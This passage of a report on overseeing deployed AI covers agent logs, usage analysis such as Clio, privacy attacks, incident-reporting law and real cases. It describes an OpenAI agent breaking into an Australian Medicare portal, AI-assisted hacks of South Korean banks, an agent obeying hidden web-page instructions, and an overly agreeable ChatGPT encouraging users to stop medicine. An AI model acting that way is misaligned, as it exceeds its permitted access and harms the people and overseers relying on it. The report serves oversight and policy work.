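A credential shows who sent the payment request, but the bank and the customer need a log of what the agent did to find out why it was sent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends recording each agent's actions, its messages to other agents, its intermediate results and the relevant context. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires such logs.

Suppose the £300 goes to a fraudster instead of the airline. The log might show that the agent read a web page containing hidden instructions and then changed the account number, or that the customer typed the wrong number. Without the log, the bank could trace the payment to the right agent and still blame the wrong person.

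The company that runs an AI agent usually keeps the log of the agent's actions, and that company may be the one at fault. The log is more trustworthy if a service the agent used, such as a bank, keeps its own record of the requests it received, because the company cannot change both. Some agents can also alter records on the computers they run on, so the log should be stored where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them.

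### Agents without identifiers

If the travel agent has no identifier, the bank sees an internet address, a login and how the software behaves. The agent may look the same as the customer using a browser. The bank can block traffic that seems automated, but doing so would also block some customers, including people who use screen readers.

Investigators can still try to trace the agent to the person running it. The login leads to an account holder, and the internet address may lead to a cloud company that knows who rented the machine. If the agent uses a hosted model, the host may have a record of the exchange. The bank could give investigators a unique payment reference that it sent to the agent, and the host could search for it. This takes time and usually requires a court order, and the search fails if the host has deleted the record.

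An agent built on an open-weight model can run on a private computer behind a VPN, with stolen login details. Only its owner then has a complete record. A rule requiring identifiers would not reach such an agent directly, but banks and shops could refuse important transactions from agents without credentials. That would protect payments much better than it would protect public discussion sites that let people post without proving who they are.

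### The loss of anonymity

Identifiers and watermarks need not reveal the user. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that can identify a person, organisation or chat, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a watermark. An agent's credential could likewise contain a random number instead of a name, and the issuer would reveal the name only if a court ordered it. If the agent used a different number for each website, the websites could not combine their records to track the user.

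*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding information about the user in AI-generated content, so that investigators can extract it when someone misuses the content. This could help the victim of a fake sexual image find out who made it. It could also help a government find out who used a chatbot to improve the wording of a leaflet criticizing it, because whoever holds the key for extracting the information decides what counts as misuse.

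Criminals can avoid a mark that identifies the user by using an open-weight model, while most users of hosted services would have their text marked without thinking about it. That makes such marks hard to justify for ordinary text. They are easier to justify for an agent that moves money, because the bank already has to know whose account it is.

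## What developers and hosts can learn from usage records

The company that hosts a model has a much fuller record of its use than anyone could get from watermarks or agents' credentials. For each conversation, its servers typically record the user's prompts, the model's answers, any tools the model used, such as web search, and what those tools returned. They also record the account, the time, the model version and the number of tokens, which the company needs for billing.

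Billing data show how many accounts use a model and how often, but not what people use it for. Learning that requires reading the conversations. Employees could not read millions of messages a day, and most users would not want them to, so several companies have built systems in which an AI model reads the conversations and employees see only general descriptions and totals. Anthropic has published the most detail about its system, Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights.

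### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes each step. A woman might ask Claude to help her tell her employer, a small bakery, that she needs time off for chemotherapy. If her conversation is in the random sample, Claude answers a set question about it, such as what the user wants, and has instructions to omit private details. It might write, "The user wants help writing to an employer about medical leave."

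Another model turns this summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard method called k-means then sorts the summaries into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centre points and assigns each summary to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the assigning and moving until the groups stop changing. The woman's summary would probably join others about letters to employers.

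Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. For each remaining group, Claude reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Finally, Claude removes any description that could identify a person or a small organisation. A business with 15 employees counts as small, so Claude should remove a description that pointed to the bakery. An analyst would see only what share of conversations were requests for help with letters about medical leave.

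Analysing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so cost is not a serious obstacle for a large provider.

### Accuracy and errors

Anthropic tested the whole Clio process on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Employees also checked Claude's summaries of 200 real conversations. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the randomly chosen conversations and 98% of those that safety software had flagged. Most errors occurred when the summary of a long conversation left out some of its subjects. In a separate check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in the groups Clio had put them in.

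These figures apply only to the subjects of conversations, because the 2024 tests did not cover judgements about how a user feels or how Claude behaved. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. The instructions for describing groups also favour clear statements of harm, so ordinary help with a legal question may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. It recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories instead, including one for "nothing notable".

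The minimum group size protects privacy but hides rare events, such as one person planning a serious crime. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore runs Clio without the minimum size or the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to accounts. Anthropic used this to find many accounts requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked harmless, but together they revealed a spam operation. Even then, Clio looks for patterns across conversations, so it can miss a single dangerous one.

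### What the records show about users

In 2025 OpenAI and a Harvard economist published a study of about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. Guidance accounted for 28.3% of them, writing for 28.1% and seeking information for 21.3%, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. The share of use unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, as Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports. People may have started using ChatGPT for work and then found personal uses for it, or newer users may have had different needs. The study left out business accounts, so some work use may have dropped out of the figures when employers bought ChatGPT for their staff.

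OpenAI now updates its figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* draws on messages from July 2024 to September 2026, again only from accounts that individuals usually manage. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, June 2026) reported that people were using ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks.

Anthropic publishes a similar series, the Economic Index. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude's answers about conversations to estimate several things, including task difficulty, how independently Claude worked and whether it succeeded. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) tracks use by the hour and classifies what each conversation produces. It also surveys users, because conversation records could not show how AI affected people's work outside their sessions with Claude.

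Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the programming agent Claude Code, from about 235,000 people. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

Companies have also looked for signs of distress. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same figure for users who seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the first rate still held, it would apply to 1.8 million of the 1.2 billion people who now use ChatGPT each week.

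Even a low rate of false alarms can distort an estimate of something so rare. If a classifier caught every user in that 0.15% but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users, 40% of the people it flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI cautioned that small changes in measurement could greatly affect the numbers. The records also cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone's distress worse or whether already distressed people turned to it for help.

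The subject of a conversation is an even poorer guide. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that 1.9% of conversations in the 2025 study were about relationships and personal reflection, a category that includes a lot of ordinary advice.

### What NIST found missing

In March 2026 the US standards agency NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories, which the table applies to the bank's chatbot.

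| Category | Question about the chatbot | What the host's records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still answer mortgage questions correctly? | Its answers, but often not whether they were right |
| Operations | Is it available and fast enough? | Most faults on the host's own servers |
| Human factors | Do customers understand its answers or trust them too much? | What customers typed, but not what they believed |
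| Security | Is anyone attacking or misusing it? | Suspicious requests and patterns |
| Compliance | Does the bank follow the law and the host's terms? | What the chatbot said, but not the bank's other decisions |
| Large-scale impacts | Are customers better or worse off? | Very little, because the effects come later and elsewhere |

Intent is hard to infer from any of these records. A nurse and someone in danger might use the same words to ask how much of a drug is fatal. Someone with a harmful plan can also invent an innocent reason, or divide the work among several companies' models so that no single company sees the plan. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot determine what a user intended.

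User feedback can be unrepresentative. One workshop participant told NIST that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. For example, 900 of the bank's customers might be satisfied with the chatbot and 100 dissatisfied. If 2% of the satisfied customers and 20% of the dissatisfied ones respond, the bank receives 18 good reviews and 20 bad ones. It would conclude that most customers were unhappy, when only a tenth were. Feedback can also be too favourable, since customers may like a confident answer that is wrong.

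Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers have neglected how people interact with AI. The subject made up a larger share of the comments at the workshops than of the published work they reviewed. They found little research on who uses AI systems or how long-term use changes people's behaviour. A children's homework helper and a doctor's assistant might run on the same model, but an error could have very different consequences for their users. But to tell such users apart, a provider might have to collect more personal information.

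### Missing users and unpublished results

A developer's records leave out most uses of its published weights, because those uses take place on other companies' servers or on users' own computers.

Business use is also hard to study. Providers promise many business customers confidentiality, and some contracts forbid them to keep conversations. According to Rao and colleagues, such promises can prevent a provider from sharing information even when it would like to. Some employees use personal accounts at work, so their conversations appear in the records of individual users, and their employers may not know about this use.

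Many people use several providers. Someone might write letters with ChatGPT and code with Claude, so each company would see only part of what they do, and adding up the companies' user numbers would count them twice. The companies' results are also hard to combine because they use different categories. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares studies by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all matched conversations to a US government list of work tasks. Microsoft and OpenAI used broad activities from the list, while Anthropic used narrower tasks and grouped them itself.

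The companies also decide what to publish. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." A company could publish accurate figures about programming every month and never mention emotional dependence. It might also say little for an honest commercial reason, since detailed figures could help competitors.

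### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, often because they don't want to tell another person. Someone who asks for help with a letter may not know that a model will also summarise the conversation for research, and a line in a privacy policy is weak evidence that they agreed to it. Statistics can also harm people without identifying them. If a report linked speakers of a minority language with an embarrassing or illegal request, others might hold it against all speakers of that language.

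The technical protections may also fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations they targeted. Anthropic had hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to audit results it planned to publish from real conversations, and in two weeks they could not identify any user. Anthropic considers attacks like the one in *CLIOPATRA* possible but impractical against its live system. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. The audit is good evidence that those results were safe to publish, but it did not test the *CLIOPATRA* attack.

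Governments are a more serious threat to privacy because they can demand the conversations themselves. In May 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The order applied to new conversations until September. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers, so large companies had more protection than individuals. Police or security services could also seek stored conversations.

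A tool like Clio could make such searches much easier. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about US politics and voting, and then used Clio to group them. Employees reviewed some of the groups and closed accounts that had broken the company's rules, mostly by producing campaign material. Anthropic was looking for election interference, but an authoritarian government could order a provider to find the regime's critics in the same way. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic strictly limits who can see the results, and that Clio did not support analysis by location. Those are the company's choices, and a government with power over it could overrule them.

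Providers often reply that they already store conversations to run their services and investigate abuse, so producing statistics from them adds little risk. This is a good argument if the provider would have kept the same records anyway, but a much weaker one if the demand for monitoring leads companies to keep more conversations or keep them longer. The surest protection is to delete the text soon after analysing it, so that neither thieves nor governments can obtain it from the provider. But researchers could then not recheck the results, and investigators might lose evidence of a crime.

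### Donated conversations

Researchers can avoid depending on companies by asking users for their conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) studied participants' own ChatGPT histories. Over time, participants treated ChatGPT as a companion more often and told it more about themselves. They also came to follow a suggestion from ChatGPT in four times as many conversations. Histories like these show how individuals change, which a company cannot learn from a random sample of separate conversations. Participants could also donate histories from every provider they use.

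The main weakness of donated conversations is that the people who donate them may not be typical. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that none of the three public collections it uses is a random sample of AI use. One of them, WildChat, contains conversations from people who found a free public chatbot and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. *ShareChat* (2025) warns that asking for consent before a conversation can introduce observer bias, since people may write differently when they know someone will read it. Its own collection consists of conversations users had already made public, which are unlikely to include their most private ones. A donated conversation may also contain secrets about a friend who never agreed to share them.

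Public collections are also small and often out of date. The AI Observatory, which Reuel helps lead, combined seven of them into a set of 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users and 52 models. It covers far more models than any one company's report, but the conversations date from 2023 to 2025, before AI agents were so widely used. *sharetrawl*, a newer collection, puts the usual delay at six to twelve months.

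### Safer statistics

Companies can also publish only totals. OpenAI says the researchers behind its Signals figures did not see users' messages. Software removed identifying details, and classifiers then labelled the text. OpenAI publishes figures for regions such as American states only when they meet its privacy thresholds.

Differential privacy gives a stronger, mathematical guarantee. The company adds a small random number to each total before publishing it, so the published figure would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's conversations were included. If 10,000 people asked about chemotherapy, the company might publish 10,012. A change of 12 hardly affects a total that large, but it could exceed the true count for a small town. Tamkin and colleagues found the method difficult to apply to Clio because Clio produces written descriptions as well as numbers. Annamalai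 and colleagues point to another system, Urania, that offers formal guarantees.

Even if the published totals were perfectly protected, a government could still demand the original conversations, and a company could still publish only the totals it liked.

### Access for outside researchers

In spring 2026 Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR design their own studies of Claude. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio and saw only Clio's results. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules, but otherwise had no say in what they published. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes the programme and gives early findings.

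The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, which affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people directed the work and Claude assisted. These results depend on which work Claude classified as consequential, and the researchers could not read the conversations to check the classifications.

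The researchers could test their questions only on WildChat, where people chat more casually than they do with Claude. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's conversations. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups. It also removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mainly to avoid revealing how people had got around its safeguards. It told the researchers why it made these changes.

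The programme addresses part of Reuel's complaint, because outsiders chose the questions and could publish results that embarrassed the company. But Anthropic chose the researchers, paid for the analysis and left out business customers. It also found the programme slow and expensive to run, and has not decided how far to expand it.

Regulators could get around some of these limits. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* notes that they can have deeper access than independent researchers, including to a system's logs. A regulator could require every large provider to answer the same questions, using the same categories, and to publish the results whatever they were. Independent auditors could check the AI's classifications against conversations from users who consented. The government would receive only percentages, so it would not need to see anyone's conversations. The government would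 still have to rely on surveys and donated conversations to learn about people who run models on their own computers.

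## Reporting incidents and the duties in law

A company's usage records may show that something has gone wrong, but nobody else will know unless the company reports it. An incident report records a harm or near miss involving AI and is sent to an authority or a public database. Ideally, someone then investigates, fixes the cause and warns others who might have the same problem. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, several of these steps took weeks or months.

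### The Medicare breach, from detection to lesson

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

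| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds and documents the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia notices the email | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Its security team confirms the vulnerability | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber officials find out | By 19 September | 9 days after the email |

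Detection took the longest. OpenAI found the breach only when it went back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and then waited about a month to tell the agency. It reported a "security vulnerability" by email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, deleted data or kept a way back in, and offered to brief the agency and supply evidence.

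Services Australia began strengthening the portal's security while it was still checking OpenAI's account. But an email to one agency does not warn the others, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

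The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The public learned the details of the delays in late November, because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for the documents. Other governments could learn from the documents that they need a monitored address for AI incidents and a rule about whom to tell next.

### Who has to report what

Several laws now require AI companies to report incidents. The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as people use it. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious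 AI incidents* (2025) lists the aims of this reporting as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust.

The Act also covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computer operations. A voluntary code of practice describes how their providers can comply.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
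|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | National market surveillance authority | Set by each country |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, as above | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
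| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As for Article 55 | None of its own; the fines for breaking Article 55 still apply |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
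| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Most of the deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, or has good reason to believe that one happened. OpenAI would not have broken any of them during the 54 days before it documented the Medicare breach. Counting from 12 August, it would have had to report by 15 August under New York's rule, and by 27 August under a 15-day limit. A company that checks its agents' records once a year could therefore meet the deadline but report much later than one that checks daily. Article 72 addresses this better than a deadline alone because it requires the provider to look for problems.

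The code of practice also asks companies to search for incidents outside their own records, for example in news stories and research papers, and to make it easy for users to report them. After a first report, a company sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Without that protection, a company's lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible.

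California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes a loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, that kills or injures someone. It also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only category that does not require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

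The state will publish only anonymous summaries of the reports, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, and it keeps details of unfixed flaws from attackers. But another developer whose model has the same fault may learn too little from a summary to recognise it.

### Duties in force in December 2026

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Article 55 duty on providers of general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those providers since August 2026.

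The position of Articles 72 and 73 is less clear. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

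The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, as the outline in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they seem to follow the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that duties the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates.

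The two articles probably have little practical effect yet, because they apply to high-risk systems and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. A bank whose lending software discriminated against women this month could argue that the software was not yet legally high-risk. A cautious bank would report the discrimination anyway, but a regulator would find it hard to punish a bank that did not.

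The bank would also have to work out which law applied. European financial firms already report major computer failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance would require them to file a separate AI Act report only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions. Banks would avoid reporting the same failure twice, but a search of AI Act reports alone would miss many AI failures in finance.

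Under the amendments, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's AI Office will also generally supervise a system if the same company, or group of companies, makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. National authorities will continue to supervise the rest, including most deployers, so evidence about one popular model may be split between two bodies.

The United States has no equivalent federal duty. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make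 developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Such an evaluator at OpenAI might have learned of the Medicare breach in August, before the company had decided whom to tell.

### Testing the rules on OpenAI's cases

The Medicare breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in California. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far less than $1 billion, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. July's break-in at Hugging Face would be hard to fit into the definition for much the same reasons. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches is a closer match, but the code interprets European law, and it is doubtful whether that law covers an internal model attacking an Australian server.

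OpenAI disclosed many incidents anyway. Fortune reported in October that the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by the 16th of that month, most of them from May or June. This is useful evidence, since outsiders could hardly have discovered what agents did inside a private training run. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish and when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 19 include every serious case it found. They also cannot calculate a rate, because the company has not said how many runs it checked closely enough to notice such behaviour.

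The strongest argument for a wider duty is that near misses warn of disasters. An agent that breaks into a statistics portal could do much more damage in a hospital's network, and it makes little sense to wait until one does. A duty to report every unauthorised intrusion by an AI agent would have covered the Medicare case without requiring anyone to judge how serious it was.

Critics of a wider duty reasonably argue that if companies must report every odd action by millions of agents, officials will receive more reports than they can read and may overlook the important ones. Companies might also investigate less, to avoid finding incidents they would have to report. Limiting the duty to a narrow list of specific events, such as intrusions and escapes from a test environment, would prevent most of the excess reports. Companies would also need a duty to search for these events, as in Article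 72.

### The South Korean bank hacks

In autumn 2026 a hacker used AI to attack South Korean banks. At least nine banks disclosed attacks or were named as targets in local news reports, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. At Shinhan Bank alone, they exposed the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers.

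The American security company CrowdStrike traced the attacks to one internet address. The server at that address was running ARTEX, a free Chinese program that uses AI to look for weaknesses in computer networks. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so it sends requests to one hosted elsewhere. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that this copy mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also ran sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code with models from two other companies, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6.

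Several companies may have been able to notice the attack. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller of API access, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). The reseller could have seen the requests and the account that sent them. Whoever hosted the model could have seen the requests too, but probably only under the reseller's name.

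Investigators know what they do about the AI largely because the attacker carelessly left folders open. In them, CrowdStrike found ARTEX settings and histories of Claude Code sessions. In one session, the user asked where criminals sell stolen Korean data. In another, the user requested a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher in the Chinese province of Guangdong. The résumé details may be false. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the user had first entered a birth date that would make them 19. It is also unclear how much of this work Anthropic's models did, since Claude Code was sometimes running other companies' models.

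A bank's breach report normally describes what data the bank lost and how the intruder got in, but the bank cannot see which model planned the attack. A host can see the model but may not know that an attack succeeded, or even that the target is real, because security professionals send similar requests when they test their clients' systems. Someone has to compare the bank's records with the host's to link the model to the breach. None of the laws in the table clearly requires this comparison when someone uses a Chinese model to steal data in South Korea.

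If a more careful attacker had run an open-weight model on a private machine and locked the folders, investigators might never have learned that the attacker used AI. Reports from victims would still have shown a wave of similar attacks, enough to start warning other banks. South Korea's financial regulator issued a consumer alert on 6 October, six days after the attacks came to light. Its chairman, Lee Eog-weon, admitted that the government's early response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

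The developer of ARTEX responded by ending public releases and support, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The program's GitHub page disappeared, but people who had already downloaded ARTEX could keep their copies, as with published weights.

### What public incident databases collect

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes three public databases of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions and publishes them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI-related headlines from around the world. MIT's AI Risk Repository labels entries from the AI Incident Database with details such as the kind of risk involved.

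Most entries describe events that reached the news. One records that police in New Orleans used facial-recognition software that the city had banned. This is a real harm, but the entry is about the police department's conduct and would not help an engineer measure how often the software misidentifies people. Dai and colleagues point out that adding up such entries shows only roughly how often different kinds of news event occur.

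The frequency of incidents in a database of news reports can differ greatly from the frequency of harm. Suppose AI agents break into two government websites in a year, and chatbots give 2,000 people wrong advice about welfare benefits. Newspapers cover both break-ins but only one in every 1,000 cases of bad advice. The database will contain two incidents of each kind, and a minister who used it to set priorities would think the problems were equally common.

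Press coverage also favours famous companies and countries with many English-speaking reporters. If editors become more interested in AI, the number of recorded incidents will rise even if AI causes no more harm. The databases are useful for showing that a type of failure can happen and for collecting examples to study, but they are a poor basis for claims that AI incidents have doubled or that one company's models are safer than another's.

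### Combining complaints from the public

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. Users posted examples in which it supported conspiracy theories or encouraged them to stop taking their medicine. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues use this case to show that ordinary users can find faults a developer's tests have missed. But this fault affected nearly everyone and produced funny or shocking screenshots. If a model gives bad answers only to people with a rare disease, their posts may never attract enough attention for the company to notice.

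Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic method called aggregated individual reporting. People who use a particular AI system, or are affected by it, report experiences that seem wrong. An administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns, and takes a specified action if it finds one. The administrator might be the developer, a customer or an outsider. For example, a hospital could collect doctors' reports about software that writes up appointments, discover that it often makes mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule, and warn its staff. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that meets their whole definition.

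A single bad experience may be a fluke, so the administrator needs a way to decide when complaints form a pattern. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) treats this decision as a sequential hypothesis test, which an analyst can update after every report.

Suppose a charity collects complaints about a bank's AI lending system, and people over 60 make up 20% of applicants. If the system treats all ages alike, and all ages complain equally readily, about 20% of complaints should come from people over 60. But if the charity runs an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every complaint, it will almost certainly get a false alarm if it continues for long enough.

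One solution is to keep a running score that behaves like the winnings in a fair game. The score starts at 1. The charity multiplies it by 1.8 when a complaint comes from someone over 60 and by 0.8 when it comes from anyone else. If 20% of complaints come from the older group, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of its *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the charity looks. Now suppose that 12 of the first 30 complaints come from people over 60. The score is

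1.8<sup>12</sup> × 0.8<sup>18</sup> ≈ 20.8

and the charity has grounds to investigate. With only 6 such complaints, the expected number, the score would have fallen to about 0.16.

If the charity watches ten groups at once, it should wait for a score of 200 instead of 20, because watching more groups gives more chances of a fluke. If 40% of complaints still came from people over 60, reaching that score would take about 52 complaints instead of 30. Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried their method on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, and it identified groups that researchers already knew to be at higher risk.

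The test's main weakness is that it assumes everyone is equally likely to complain. If people over 60 were twice as likely as others to complain about the same treatment, they would file a third of the complaints against a fair system, and the score would typically reach 20 after about 64 complaints. A group that rarely complains could suffer serious discrimination without raising the score. The charity can prevent some false alarms by testing against a share higher than 20%, but it will then detect real problems more slowly. An alarm should therefore lead to a request for the bank's lending records, not directly to a fine.

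A competitor could also abuse the complaints process by submitting hundreds of invented complaints. The administrator can make this harder by asking for a transcript or an application number. Some honest users will also send in strange answers they provoked for fun. During the ChatGPT episode, people posted monologues they had got the model to write for unsavoury fictional characters.

### What drug safety adds

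Drug regulators have combined reports from doctors and patients for decades, and their main problem is that most people never report. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported, with the middle half of the studies ranging from 82% to 98%. If a regulator receives 60 reports, there may have been 1,000 cases, but that range allows for anything from about 330 to 3,000. AI harms may be even harder to count, because a person refused a loan may not know that AI was involved.

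Analysts can learn from comparing reports with one another even when they don't know how many incidents went unreported. Suppose 4% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs. The ratio of 4 suggests a problem worth studying. An AI regulator could make the same comparison between two versions of a model. However, publicity can distort the ratio, because doctors report more of the cases they see after a news story links a drug to liver damage.

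A few reports may be enough if somebody can act on them. In July 1999, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that doctors stop using RotaShield, a new vaccine against rotavirus, while researchers studied its risk. The American vaccine reporting system, VAERS, had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in babies who had been given the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it in October. The reports named a specific product, officials knew roughly how many doses doctors had given, and a public body had the staff to investigate and the authority to advise every doctor in the country.

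Reports about AI often lack these details. Users may not know which version of the model they used, and the company may have replaced it by the time an investigator looks. Agent identifiers and logs would help, as would a button that automatically attached the model's version to a complaint.

### What aviation adds

Aviation safety reporting in the United States grew out of a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and it hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

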